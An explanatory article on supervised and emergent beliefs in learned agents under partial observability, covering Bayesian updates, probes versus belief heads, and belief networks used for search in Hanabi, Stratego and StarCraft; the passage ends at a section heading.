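# Supervised and emergent beliefs in learned agents

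## True states, beliefs and the places where training labels enter

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a program that receives observations and chooses actions. Its observations usually leave out something that matters, such as an opponent's cards, the far side of a wall or the contents of a closed box. An agent does better if it keeps track of what the unseen part might be. The standard way to do this is with a *belief*, a probability distribution over the possible situations given everything the agent has observed and done.

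Neural networks acquire beliefs in two ways. If developers have logs of the environment's true state, they can train a network to predict that state, and its output is a *supervised belief*. They can also train a network only for reward, or only to predict the next observation, and then look for information about the true state in its internal activations. If the activations contain this information, it is an *emergent belief*, meaning one that the network was not trained to output.

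### Two doors and a noisy sensor

Suppose an object is behind one of two doors, left or right with equal probability. The agent has a sensor that reads "left" or "right". Each reading is correct 80% of the time, and errors are independent across readings. The *true state* is everything about the environment that matters for what happens next, including what the agent cannot see. In this example, it is which door hides the object. The *history* is the sequence of observations and actions so far, such as two "left" readings in a row. The agent's *memory* is the set of activations in which its network carries information about the history. Many papers call the true state the "hidden state", but machine learning also uses that phrase for a network's memory. The *policy* is the rule by which the agent chooses its actions.

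Before any reading, the belief puts 0.5 on the left door. Then the sensor reads "left". That happens 80% of the time when the object is on the left and 20% of the time when it is on the right, so Bayes' rule gives

0.5 × 0.8 ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

A second "left" starts from 0.8 instead of 0.5:

0.8 × 0.8 ÷ (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.64 ÷ 0.68 ≈ 0.94

A "right" at that point would have taken the belief back to 0.5.

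Nothing moves in this example. Usually the agent's actions, or chance, change the true state between observations, and the update has to allow for that. Researchers call the general problem a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. "Markov" means that the current true state and action fix the probabilities of whatever comes next, so that earlier events add nothing. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, give the update as

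b′(s′) = O(o | s′, a) × Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s) ÷ P(o | b, a)

where b is the old belief, a the action and o the new observation. T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a turns state s into state s′, and O(o | s′, a) is the probability of observing o once it has. The sum carries the old belief through the change. O then weights each candidate state by how well it accounts for the observation, and the denominator makes the total come to 1. If the object had a 10% chance of switching doors between readings, the belief of 0.8 would fade to 0.74 before the second "left", which would lift it only to about 0.92.

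A belief computed this way, from known T and O, is the *exact belief*. It is often impossible to compute. Sinha and Mahajan (2024), in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, point out that the calculation requires perfect knowledge of the environment's dynamics, which a learning agent lacks, and that it takes a lot of computation even for an agent with that knowledge.

### How much an agent has to remember

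Kaelbling and colleagues describe a robot in an office building whose sensors sometimes confuse a corridor with a corner. If the robot reacts only to its latest observation, it does the same thing in every place that looks the same, so it cannot reliably find a room. Remembering the most probable state works better but is still inadequate.

The two-door example shows why, using the payoffs from the "tiger problem" in the same paper: +10 for opening the correct door, −100 for opening the wrong one, and −1 for taking another reading. If the agent opens a door that it believes is correct with probability p, its expected payoff is 110p − 100. This is −12 after one "left" reading and about +3.5 after two. An agent with one decision left should therefore take another reading in the first case and open the door in the second, even though the same door is more probable in both cases.

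The exact belief keeps enough information about the history to choose the best action. The expected reward of any action and the probability of each possible next observation are both averages over true states, weighted by the belief. The next belief follows from the current belief, the action and that observation. The readings "left, left" and "left, right, left, left" both lead to a belief of 0.94, so any plan followed from there has the same expected future rewards in both cases, and the best action is the same. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, state this in terms of the Q-function, which gives the largest expected sum of future rewards (later ones counting for less) after a given history and action. The Q-function depends on the history only through the belief.

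An agent can act well without holding a belief. In the two-door problem, it could count how far "left" readings are ahead of "right" ones. Kaelbling and colleagues found that the optimal policy for the tiger problem, where the sensor is right 85% of the time, is to keep listening until one side leads by two. With a sensor that is right 65% of the time, the lead has to be five. Such an agent contains no probability, but somebody who knows the sensor can convert the count into one. For a sensor that is right 80% of the time, a lead of d readings corresponds to a belief of 4ᵈ ÷ (4ᵈ + 1).

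Some summaries of an agent's past readings discard information needed to compute the exact belief. An agent that keeps only its last two readings cannot distinguish "left, left, left, right", where the exact belief is 0.94, from "left, right", where it is 0.5. Sinha and Mahajan give a finite window of recent observations as a simple example of a memory that may be insufficient.

*Approximate Information State for Approximate Planning and Reinforcement Learning* (Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues, 2022) gives two general conditions under which an agent can do as well with a summary of its history as with the full history. Together with the action, the summary must determine the expected immediate reward and the probabilities of its own next value as accurately as the full history does. The proof runs backwards in time. At the last step only the immediate reward counts, and the summary determines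 that. At each earlier step, the value of an action is its expected immediate reward plus the expected value of the next summary, and the current summary determines both.

The full history trivially passes this test, as does the exact belief, but summaries much smaller than the belief can pass too. Subramanian and colleagues give the example of a state with two parts that evolve independently, where the reward depends on only one of them, so the agent can ignore the other. If a lamp flickers in the corridor outside the two doors, the exact belief covers the lamp as well as the object, but an agent that learns from reward has no reason to keep track of the lamp. Training for reward therefore pushes the agent towards a sufficient summary, which may be a belief, part of one, or a count. The agent may still be playing perfectly when a researcher can't find the whole belief in its memory.

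### Why logged answers teach probabilities

Suppose the developers have logs of many episodes, and each log records which door hid the object. A network can learn probabilities from these *state labels*, even though each label is a definite "left" or "right" and never a probability such as 0.8.

Take all the episodes in which the agent has had exactly one reading and the reading was "left". The label is "left" in 80% of them. The network sees only the reading, so it has to give the same output in every one; call its probability for the left door q. The usual training objective is the log loss (also called cross-entropy), which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the label. Its average over these episodes is

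−0.8 ln q − 0.2 ln(1 − q)

The loss is 0.69 at q = 0.5, falls to its minimum of 0.50 at q = 0.8, the exact belief, and rises to 0.64 at q = 0.95. As q approaches 1, the loss grows without limit, because a fifth of the labels are "right" and the network gives them almost no probability.

The same holds for any number of states. Write p(s | h) for the true posterior, meaning the probability of state s given history h, and q(s | h) for the network's output. Adding and subtracting the same term splits the expected loss in two:

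−Σₛ p(s | h) ln q(s | h) = −Σₛ p(s | h) ln p(s | h) + Σₛ p(s | h) ln [p(s | h) ÷ q(s | h)]

The first term on the right is the entropy of the true state given the history, which measures the uncertainty that remains once the history is known. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the posterior and the output. As *Machine Learning* (2025) explains, the entropy does not depend on the network, and the divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. Minimising the log loss therefore moves the output towards the posterior.

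The developers did not have to specify that the sensor is right 80% of the time, and they may not know it themselves. The frequencies in the logs supply T, O and the starting probabilities, so state labels can replace the known dynamics that Bayes' rule requires. But someone must be able to log the true state, which is easy in a simulator or a card game and often impossible elsewhere.

The derivation describes the minimum of the loss, which a real network may not reach if it is too small or the logs contain too few examples of an unusual history. The posterior it approaches also reflects how often each state occurs in the logs. If the object was on the left in 70% of the logged episodes, a well-trained network will assign "left" a probability of 0.90 after one "left" reading, which is wrong for an agent deployed where the doors are equally likely.

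The choice of loss also matters. Suppose the developers ask for a position instead of a probability for each door, and penalise the squared error. The left door is at −1 metre and the right door is at +1 metre. The expected squared error equals the variance of the object's position plus the squared distance between the output and the mean position, so the best output is the mean. After one "left" reading, the mean is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 1 = −0.6, a point on the wall where the object never is. With two doors, a reader can still recover the probability of 0.8 from −0.6. With a third door in the middle, this is no longer possible, because an output of 0 fits both an object that is certainly in the middle and one that is equally likely to be at either outer door. The office robot of Kaelbling and colleagues has the same problem when it is almost sure that it is in the northeast corner of either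 the fourth or the seventh floor. If the two floors are equally likely, its average position is halfway between the fifth and sixth floors.

### Where the labels go

A developer with logs of the true state can use them in several places, and that choice determines what we can conclude from an accurate belief.

One option is a *belief network*, a separate network that takes the history and outputs a probability for each door. The agent's policy, a search procedure that plans the agent's moves, or both may use this output. If neither does, the belief network is still informative about the doors, but its accuracy isn't evidence about anything inside the agent.

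A *belief head* is an output attached to the agent's own memory. The developer trains it together with the agent, usually by adding the log loss on the state labels to the agent's existing loss. Gradients from errors in the predicted door then update the weights that build the memory, so the labels shape what the agent remembers, whether or not its reward would have.

The developer can instead leave the agent unchanged and train a *probe*, a small model that predicts the door from the agent's activations. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced linear probes as a general tool for inspecting deep networks. They compared probes to thermometers because a probe should take a measurement without altering what it measures.

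The last arrangement uses no state labels to train the agent or anything attached to it. If the dynamics are known, the researcher can compute the exact belief with Bayes' rule and measure how much of it the agent's memory contains. Lambrechts and colleagues did this for agents that learned from reward alone. Another researcher could probe the same agent using labels, in which case only the method of measurement would differ.

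On paper a probe and a belief head are almost the same thing. Let m be the agent's memory, which the agent's weights θ compute from the history. A linear output is

q = softmax(Wm + c)

where W and c are the output's own weights and softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities. For the probe and for the belief head alike, the developer takes the same labels, computes the same log loss and adjusts W and c to reduce it. With the belief head the gradient also adjusts θ. With the probe it stops at m. Alain and Bengio note that in the TensorFlow library a single instruction, stop_gradient, is enough to block it.

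That one instruction changes what a low loss means. The expected loss of either output has three parts:

- the entropy of the true state given the history, which nothing can reduce;
- the extra entropy that comes from knowing only the memory instead of the full history, which is what the agent has forgotten;
- the divergence between the posterior given the memory and the output q, which is what the output failed to extract.

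The middle part cannot be negative, because the memory is computed from the history and processing cannot add information. Alain and Bengio make the same point about successive layers of a network, calling it the data processing inequality. Training a probe reduces only the last part. Training a belief head reduces the last two, because the gradient can also change how the memory is computed so that it loses less information.

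If an agent's memory holds only its latest reading, a perfect probe on it outputs 0.8 for the indicated door. The object is behind that door 80% of the time, so the probabilities are well calibrated, but they don't become more accurate with more readings. After two readings the probe's expected loss is still 0.50, against 0.37 for the exact belief. After four readings of "left" the probe still gives 0.8, while the exact belief is above 0.99. Good calibration therefore doesn't show that the agent combines evidence over time. To test that, a researcher has to compare the probe's output with the exact belief, or at least look at histories where the latest reading and the accumulated evidence disagree.

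Guo, Azar and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Predictive Belief Representations*, show what a probe can reveal when the memory does combine evidence. They trained recurrent networks on the observations and actions of agents that moved at random. In one version, the network was trained to distinguish the real future observation from a randomly drawn one, given the actions in between. They used the true position only to train separate read-out networks, whose gradients never reached the memory. In a simple grid room, the agent saw a five-by-five patch around itself. While only empty floor was in view, the read-out spread its probability over many cells and used the agent's movements to rule some of them out. At step 32 the agent saw the top wall, and the read-out narrowed to three neighbouring states, then settled on one about twenty steps later. In a three-dimensional world with two identical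 corridors, the read-out assigned probability to both corridors until the agent reached an exit and could look out.

One network in that study learned only to predict the next frame, and its output could represent only an average frame. The read-out still showed both corridors as possible. So the averaging problem applies to the trained output, and a memory can hold more than that output can represent.

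The memory did not hold everything, though. When Guo and colleagues placed objects at random in a small room, the read-out could no longer locate them once the agent turned away. When touching an object sent the agent back to its starting point, the networks' memory did hold the objects' positions, and the best network's read-out loss on those positions fell from 0.164 to 0.086. For a network trained to predict later observations, an object that did not affect them was much like the lamp in the corridor.

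In another room, the objects never moved. The read-out was accurate there, probably because the read-out itself had memorised the positions. A probe on the two-door agent could do the same if the object were always on the left, by setting c and ignoring m. Any claim about a probe needs controls to rule out such cases.

### What the labels buy and what they cost

State labels let a person read a belief in known units and with known error, without first interpreting the network. If a belief network outputs "left, 0.94", for example, developers can check the logs to see how often the object was on the left when the output was about 0.94. Labels also let developers choose what the belief is about. They can train the network on labels for a lamp's state, even if the agent's reward doesn't depend on the lamp.

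Training labels weaken any claim about what the agent learned by itself. If developers used labels to train an agent's memory to represent a door it cannot see, finding the door there shows that their training worked. It is not evidence that pursuing reward leads an agent to represent the unseen parts of its environment. Evidence for that must come from an agent trained without the labels. Whether such an agent has a world model, an internal representation that corresponds to the state of the world, depends on further criteria.

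There are also practical reasons to do without labels. Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, list three difficulties with giving an agent explicit beliefs. Someone has to know the environment's dynamics. The belief needs a number for every possible state, so it grows with the environment. It also covers states that are irrelevant to the task. State labels remove the first difficulty, as the log-loss argument shows, but a network trained to predict the complete true state still faces the other two. A network that learns only to predict reward avoids all three, but the researcher then has to find out what its memory holds and in what form.

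Even then, a probe shows only that the information is present. To learn whether the policy uses it, researchers need an *intervention*, in which they change the activations and check whether behaviour changes as the supposed belief would require. In the two-door case, they would take an agent that has had two "left" readings, alter its memory so that the probe gives 0.94 for the right door, and see which door the agent opens. This is much easier with a belief network whose output feeds the policy, because the developer can overwrite the probability directly. A belief head does not allow this by default, because the policy reads the same memory as the head and may not use the information that training on the labels put there.

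## Hanabi and Stratego: a separate network trained on the hidden cards and pieces

Games suit belief networks because the program that runs the game stores every card and piece and can easily log them. Researchers have trained such networks for Hanabi, a cooperative card game, and Stratego, a board wargame. In both cases they wanted an agent that could *search*, or try out moves in simulation before choosing one.

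### Why search needs a complete true state

A chess program searches by copying the current board into a simulator and playing on from there. A card-game simulator can't start until every card has a value, including the cards that the player can't see. The agent has to fill those in, play on, and repeat this many times with different guesses. If it draws each guess with the probability that the belief assigns to it, the average result estimates the value of an action:

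Q(h, a) = Σₛ b(s) Q(s, a)

Here h is the history, b is the belief, and Q(s, a) is the expected future reward of taking action a in true state s if all players then follow known policies. In the two-door problem, after two "left" readings, about 94 of every 100 simulations should start with the object on the left. The simulated agent must act only on what it could observe. If it could look behind the doors, it would have no reason to take another reading.

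A policy's memory may carry the same information as these guesses, but the policy uses it to score actions and does not output a door or a hand of cards. Nobody has a formula for converting the 512 activations in a layer of a Hanabi policy into a hand of cards. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021) point out in *Learned Belief Search* that a recurrent policy can operate on beliefs implicitly, but search has to sample from a belief explicitly.

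### Learned Belief Search in Hanabi

Hanabi players hold their cards facing outwards, so they see everyone's hand except their own. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, and each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. The team tries to play every colour in order from 1 to 5 and scores one point per card played correctly, up to 25. On each turn a player plays a card, discards one, or uses one of eight hint tokens to point out all of a partner's cards of one colour or one rank. The game ends after three wrong plays, and in the version Hu and colleagues used, the team then scores 0.

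In two-player Hanabi, players can infer what they hold from both the hints and their partner's behaviour. If the partner's policy mostly hints at cards that can be played next, a hint is evidence that the card is playable, although this is not part of the rules. SPARTA, a search method that Lerer and colleagues introduced in 2020, uses this evidence to compute the exact belief. It lists every hand the player could hold, runs the partner's policy on each one at every step, and removes the hands with which the partner would have acted differently. The list can be long because there are 25 kinds of card. A five-card hand has at most 25⁵, or about 9.8 million, ordered possibilities, and each extra card multiplies that limit by 25.

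Hu and colleagues replaced the list with a belief network. They first trained a policy by reinforcement learning, with two copies of it playing together, and then froze it. The frozen policy continuously played new simulated games, and the simulator logged each player's observations and actual hand. The logged hands served as state labels. The belief network had little opportunity to memorise old games because new ones kept replacing them.

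The belief network processes the player's history with a recurrent network and then predicts the player's own hand one card at a time, from the oldest card to the newest. Each prediction depends on the cards already filled in:

q(c₁, …, c₅ | h) = q(c₁ | h) × q(c₂ | h, c₁) × … × q(c₅ | h, c₁, …, c₄)

The training loss is the log loss, applied to a whole hand instead of a single door.

The network predicts the hidden cards one at a time, conditioning each prediction on the cards it has already sampled, because independent predictions can produce impossible hands. Suppose a player knows that two cards are the red 5 and a blue 1, but not which is which. Each card is the red 5 with probability 0.5, so sampling them independently would produce two red 5s a quarter of the time, even though the deck contains only one. Conditioning prevents this because once the first card is sampled as the red 5,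 the second must be the blue 1.

During a game, the searching player samples hands from the belief network and rejects any that contradict what the player can observe. For each candidate action, it puts the remaining hands into the simulator, takes the action, and lets the frozen policy play on for both players. This simulated continuation, called a *rollout*, stops after a set number of moves, and the policy's learned estimate of future reward replaces the rest of the game. The player chooses a different action from the frozen policy's only if that action averages at least 0.05 points more. If the belief network produces too few legal hands, the player uses the frozen policy for that move.

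The partner can see the searching player's hand, so each sampled hand implies a different history for the partner, and the program would have to replay the game from the start to rebuild the partner's memory for that hand. Hu and colleagues avoided this by designing a policy whose recurrent memory receives only public information. The cards that a player sees privately enter through a separate part of the network that has no memory.

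### How close it comes to exact search

Hu and colleagues tested the method on frozen policies that they had trained for one, five and twenty hours. With 16-move rollouts, Learned Belief Search gave on average 91% of the improvement that SPARTA gave and ran 4.6 times faster. With one-move rollouts it gave 55% and ran 35.8 times faster. The advantage grew with the size of the hand:

| Cards per hand | Frozen policy alone | Exact search (SPARTA) | Learned Belief Search, 16-move rollouts |
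|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 24.08 | 24.52 (215 seconds per game) | 24.48 (47 seconds) |
| 6 | 24.57 | 24.82 (1,747 seconds) | 24.76 (42 seconds) |
| 7, with half the hint tokens | 23.67 | ran out of memory | 24.26 (58 seconds) |

Much of the speed comes from cutting the rollouts short. When both methods played every rollout to the end of the game, the learned belief took 121 seconds per game, compared with 215 for SPARTA, and kept 77% to 84% of the improvement, depending on the policy. This comparison better measures how much the learned belief reduces playing strength.

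Oddly, the full-length rollouts did worse than the 16-move ones. Hu and colleagues suspect that full-length search more often leads to positions that the frozen policy seldom reached in training, where both the learned belief and the value estimates are less reliable. The belief prediction failed completely in 0.1% of games with full-length rollouts and in 0.0083% of games with shortened ones. Such failures matter because search is useful partly for finding good moves that the policy rarely made, and the logs contain few examples of what follows those moves.

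The researchers also measured the learned belief directly. Over 1,000 games, they compared its log loss per card with that of the exact belief and that of a belief calculated only from the hints and the count of remaining cards, which ignores everything the partner's choices imply. The learned belief was considerably better than the hints-only belief, so the network had learned some of what the partner's behaviour reveals. It was worse than the exact belief, especially late in the game. The gap between the learned and exact beliefs is probably somewhat larger than this comparison suggests, because the network was given the earlier cards when it predicted each card, while the exact belief was not.

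Even with a good policy, the belief network needs enough training time of its own. Hu and colleagues divided a fixed 24 hours of training between the policy and the belief network. More time for the policy always improved it, but search on top of the policy eventually got worse because the belief network had too little training. The best split was about 18 hours for the policy and 6 for the belief network.

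### Ataraxos and the pieces in Stratego

In Stratego, each player arranges 40 pieces in secret and wins by capturing the opponent's Flag. A piece's type stays hidden until the piece fights. There are more than 10³³ possible configurations, so no program can list them all. DeepNash, the Stratego program that DeepMind published in 2022, mostly played without search.

*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025; revised 2026) describes Ataraxos, a program that uses search. One network arranges the pieces and another chooses the moves, and both learned through self-play. After those networks were trained, the researchers trained a belief network on every position from a stream of the networks' games, using the true types of the opponent's hidden pieces as labels. The belief network has 57.1 million parameters, about four times as many as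 the move network.

The belief network's *encoder* takes a description of the board and produces a set of activations for each square, and the network keeps those for squares with a hidden enemy piece. Its *decoder* then predicts the types of these pieces one at a time, row by row, each prediction depending on the ones before it, as in Hanabi. During training the decoder receives the true types of the earlier pieces and learns to predict the next.

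The encoder's input includes, for every enemy piece, the probability of each type if the opponent had arranged and moved the pieces at random. It also includes the last 32 moves and a record of which pieces have threatened, fled from or protected others. The network therefore starts from a calculated belief and has to learn how the opponent's purposeful play should change it. These features summarise the history but omit some of its information. Sokota and colleagues found that belief networks that processed the sequence of positions directly did much better for the same amount of computation.

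The logs come from games Ataraxos played against itself, but it would face human opponents. To help the belief network handle positions that only a very different player would reach, the researchers trained it with *dropout*, which switches off a random share of a network's activations (here 20%) at each training step so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any one of them.

Before each move, Ataraxos samples possible configurations and runs 1,000 rollouts, divided among the legal moves. With 25 legal moves, that means about 40 configurations. Each rollout lasts 40 moves, after which the move network estimates the outcome. The program then adjusts the move network's probabilities instead of simply taking the move with the best average:

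π_search ∝ [exp(q̂) × ρ^0.002 × π^0.02]^(1/0.022)

Here q̂ is a move's average estimated value, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, π is the probability that the move network gave it, and ρ is its probability under a policy that picks a movable piece at random and then a random move for it. If two moves have the same π and the same ρ, the one whose q̂ is 0.022 higher is about 2.7 times as probable as the other. The two exponents determine how far search can shift the program's play from its trained policy.

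Ataraxos won 15, lost 1 and drew 4 of its 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, whom Sokota and colleagues describe as the most decorated Stratego player of all time. During the three weeks of play, Niemeijer could look for weaknesses in the program, which did not adapt to him.

### What the belief network contributed

The result against Niemeijer reflects the whole program, so we cannot infer from it how much the belief network helped. Sokota and colleagues isolated the effects of the parts by comparing the Elo ratings of different versions of Ataraxos. The difference between two Elo ratings predicts the share of the points each player will win. They warn that Elo is only a rough guide in Stratego, because strong players randomise, which narrows the margins.

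| Version | Elo (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Move network alone, no search | 2095 (2091–2100) |
| Search, with the belief for a randomly playing opponent | 2148 (2108–2188) |
| Search, with the learned belief | 2218 (2177–2266) |
| Search with the learned belief, but without the term that keeps it near the move network | 1733 (1701–1761) |

Searching with a crude belief added about 53 points, and replacing it with the learned belief added about 70 more, a lead that corresponds to an expected score of about 60%. The two intervals overlap slightly, so the learned belief probably helps, but by an uncertain amount. Removing the restraint that kept the search close to the move network lowered the rating by 485 points and left the program far weaker than the move network alone. Even with an accurate belief, the search relied too heavily on its own rollouts. These comparisons don't isolate the effect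 of dropout.

The program played top-ranked people at Barrage Stratego, a variant with eight pieces per side. The belief network was still in training when the matches began, so the move network played first without search. It beat three of the four top-ranked players over 50 games each, including Niemeijer by 26 wins to 21 with 3 draws. With search and the learned belief added, the program beat Niemeijer by 31 to 14 with 5 draws. This improvement is more impressive because he had already had 50 games to study its style, but the match doesn't separate the effect of search from that of the belief. Most of the program's strength evidently came from the move network, since it was already winning without either.

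### StarCraft: labels from human replays

State labels can also come from games the agent didn't play. *Forward Modeling for Partial Observation Strategy Games* (Synnaeve, Lin and colleagues, 2018) takes them from recordings of people playing StarCraft, a war game in which a "fog of war" hides every part of the map that a player's units can't see. Replaying a recorded game gives both the player's view and the complete map. The researchers used about 65,000 of these games to train a "defogger", which estimates how many units of each type the opponent has in each square of a coarse grid, either now or up to 30 seconds ahead.

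The defogger's unit counts are not a full belief. The network learned them by regression, so the averaging problem returns. For example, a prediction of 0.5 tanks in each of two squares might mean one tank whose position is uncertain. The output doesn't show how the counts in different squares are related, so a search procedure could not sample complete armies from it. Synnaeve and colleagues used a threshold to convert the counts to "present" or "absent".

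On those terms the defogger was much better than the rules that StarCraft programs usually rely on, such as remembering where each enemy unit was last seen. For concealed units five seconds ahead, it reached an F1 score of 0.47, against 0.27 for the best such rule. (F1 combines the share of predicted units that are really there with the share of real units that the network predicted.)

The researchers then fed the predictions to an existing rule-based program without changing its rules. Its win rate rose from 61% to 66% when it used the five-second predictions to decide what to build. Using them for tactics did not help, and using the 30-second predictions for tactics lowered the win rate to 50%. As a control, the researchers gave the program the true positions instead. Using these for building decisions also gave a 66% win rate, so the defogger's errors apparently made little difference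 there. Using the true positions for tactics lowered the win rate to 57%. The researchers had tuned the tactical rules for a player with ordinary vision, and those rules worked badly with better information, so a belief's usefulness to a particular policy has to be measured separately from its accuracy.

### A belief about players who follow the logged policy

A player's move reveals something about their cards only to the extent that they would have moved differently with other cards, so an observer needs to know the player's policy to interpret the move. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a card game in which only a referee sees the players' cards. Each player announces how likely they would be to fold, call or raise with each possible card, and the referee acts for them using the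 probabilities for their actual card. Everyone can then use Bayes' rule to update the probabilities of the cards that player might hold. In an ordinary game, players don't announce their policies, so an observer has to assume one.

A belief network gets its assumption from the logs. Suppose a concealed Stratego piece is equally likely to be a Bomb, which can't move, or a General, and it stays put when threatened. If the logged policy leaves a threatened General in place 20% of the time, the probability of a Bomb is

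0.5 × 1 ÷ (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 0.83

Against a bluffer who always leaves the General in place, the correct probability is 0.5. The belief network will still give about 0.83 however long it trains, because that is correct for the games in the logs.

Computing the belief exactly does not remove the problem. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) applies SPARTA to a Hanabi policy that imitates human games. It defines the belief as the probability of the true course of the game given what the player has observed and the assumed policy. If the partner follows another policy, the belief SPARTA computes is exact for the assumed policy but not for the one the partner is using.

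Hu and colleagues measured the effect in Hanabi by letting both players search. Each player's belief network had learned from games in which the partner followed the frozen policy, but a searching partner sometimes departed from it. The average score was 24.48 when one player searched and 24.34 when both did. The two-player score was still above the frozen policy's 24.08, so the mistaken beliefs reduced the benefit of search but did not eliminate it.

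In a competitive game, an opponent can exploit a search procedure's assumption about how they play. Brown and colleagues give the example of rock-paper-scissors with doubled stakes whenever anyone plays scissors. The best policy is to play rock and paper 40% of the time each and scissors 20%. Suppose the search treats it as certain that its opponent plays almost this policy, with rock at 40.01% and paper at 39.99%. That tiny difference can justify answering with paper every time, and an opponent who anticipates this will play scissors every time.

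Sokota and colleagues nevertheless use a self-play belief against human opponents. Their reason is that the rest of the search also assumes self-play. The move network plays both sides of the rollouts, and the value estimates are for self-play. Since the belief network approximates the posterior for self-play too, the averages approximate the values of moves in self-play, whoever the opponent is. Search then amounts to one more step of the training that produced the policy, applied only to the current position. The aim is a policy that is hard for anyone to beat, which doesn't require an accurate model of the opponent.

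The justification depends on search changing the policy only slightly. Sokota, Farina and colleagues explain in *The Update-Equivalence Framework for Decision-Time Planning* (2023) that ordinary search can harm play in cooperative games when it changes the policy so much that the original posterior no longer fits. They penalize the distance between the new and original policies, and prove that in fully cooperative games a small enough step by all players at once never lowers the expected score, provided that the original policy gives every action a nonzero probability. For two-player competitive games they have no such proof and rely on experiments in which a similar procedure reliably converges. The 485-point drop in Stratego without the penalty fits this account.

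In later Hanabi experiments, Ataraxos used the same belief-network architecture as Learned Belief Search, but with the restrained search. Its two-player score rose from 24.454 without search to 24.614 with one player searching and 24.654 with both. In five-player games, the share of perfect scores rose from 27% to 58% when everyone searched. The underlying policies differ from those of Hu and colleagues, so this isn't a controlled test of the penalty, but it shows that beliefs learned from non-searching players can support search by a whole team.

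This defence justifies using the belief in search, but not reading the output as a forecast of what Niemeijer had put on a particular square. Getting such a forecast would require checking the output against human games or training on them, as Synnaeve and colleagues did, and even then it would reflect the habits of an average player in the recordings. Hu and colleagues suggest retraining the belief network on games played with search, which would bring the training data closer to the policy in use.

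### Whose belief is it?

A separate belief network estimates what the history implies about the true state, not what the policy network represents. In both Learned Belief Search and Ataraxos, the policy was complete before belief training began, and the labels never changed its weights. The belief network has its own weights and processes the history in its own way, so it can extract evidence that the policy doesn't use.

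In the two-door example, one agent might keep count of its readings while another reacts only to the latest one. A belief network trained on logs of either agent will learn to output 0.94 after two "left" readings, because the sensor works the same way for both. The network's output doesn't show that the second agent has forgotten the first reading.

The Hanabi policy that trained for only one hour scored 15.38 alone and 19.27 when it searched using its own belief network and 16-move rollouts. The policy may have failed to work out its cards from the history, or it may have worked them out and chosen badly. Search would help in either case, so the improvement doesn't show which happened. To find out, a researcher would have to examine the policy's own memory.

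The belief network reveals regularities in the policy's behaviour. In Hanabi, it outperforms the hints-only belief because the frozen policy acts differently when its partner holds different cards. An observer could use the network to find out which cards a given hint usually indicates. But a policy can follow such a convention without representing the probabilities that an observer infers from it.

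The complete program, including search, acts on the belief network's output. Sokota and colleagues in effect intervened on that output when they replaced the learned belief with the one for a randomly playing opponent, and the program played worse. The move network's probabilities for any given position stayed the same, because that network receives no input from the belief network.

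## Belief prediction as an extra training target for the agent

The belief networks for Hanabi and Stratego left the policy's memory unchanged. Developers can also use state labels to shape that memory by training an attached belief head together with the agent. The memory then has to help the agent both earn reward and predict the state.

### The combined loss

Let θ be the weights that build the memory, ω the weights of the policy that reads it, and W and c the weights of the belief head. The training objective is

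L = L_reward(θ, ω) + λ × L_belief(θ, W, c)

L_reward is the loss that the reinforcement-learning algorithm minimises in order to increase reward. L_belief is the log loss on the state labels, and the developers choose its weight λ. The gradient for the memory weights has two parts:

∇θ L = ∇θ L_reward + λ × ∇θ L_belief

A stop-gradient between the memory and the head keeps the prediction loss from training the memory, which turns the head into a probe. Developers can instead block the gradient from the policy's loss, so that only the extra target trains the memory and the policy has to use the memory that results. *Learning State Representations from Random Deep Action-conditional Predictions* (2021) uses this second arrangement as a harsh test of extra training targets, although its targets are random predictions instead of state labels.

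The policy's weights ω do not appear in L_belief, so the labels affect the policy only by changing the memory.

The weight λ matters most when the memory is too small to hold everything. Suppose the agent in the two-door problem passes a lamp that is on half the time, and the labels record both the lamp and the door. Forgetting the lamp raises the expected belief loss by ln 2, or 0.69. Forgetting two sensor readings raises it by only 0.32, because the door is still somewhat uncertain after two readings. If the memory could hold either the lamp or the readings but not both, and λ were large, training would favour remembering the lamp, even though only the door affects the reward.

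### When reward alone is too sparse

*When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026) measured how much a state loss helps as a task gets harder. In one family of tasks, the agent and the environment write a binary number one digit at a time. The agent chooses each digit with probability 0.5, and otherwise the digit is random. The agent sees every digit and earns a reward of 1 at the end if the number is divisible by k.

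The agent needs to know the remainder so far to choose well. If k is 5 and the remainder is 3, appending a 1 gives 2 × 3 + 1 = 7, so the new remainder is 2. The history determines the remainder, so the exact belief always puts probability 1 on a single value. The agent only has to learn to compute this value and remember it.

The agent learns little of this from the reward, which is a single number given after as many as 32 steps. The random digits that follow an early choice also mostly hide that choice's effect. A state label, however, gives the correct remainder at every step. The table shows scores for an agent trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The best possible policy scores 1.

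| k | Score with reward only | Change with the state loss added |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.97 | −0.01 |
| 3 | 0.94 | +0.03 |
| 5 | 0.72 | +0.26 |
| 7 | 0.65 | +0.36 |
| 9 | 0.75 | +0.25 |
| 11 | 0.46 | +0.43 |

These are averages over five training runs, and the runs varied a lot for most of the larger values of k. For k = 2, the last digit alone determines the remainder, so the labels added nothing. The same type of network tracked the remainder perfectly when Allchin trained it only to do that, so the low scores for large k do not mean that the network was too small.

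Extra rewards can also provide a denser signal. On the k = 3 task and on one that requires an even number of 1s, Allchin used no state labels and instead gave the agent extra reward at each step for moving to a more promising state. A probe then recovered the state about as well as it did after training with the state loss. But calculating these rewards also requires the true state.

### Restricting the belief to what affects reward

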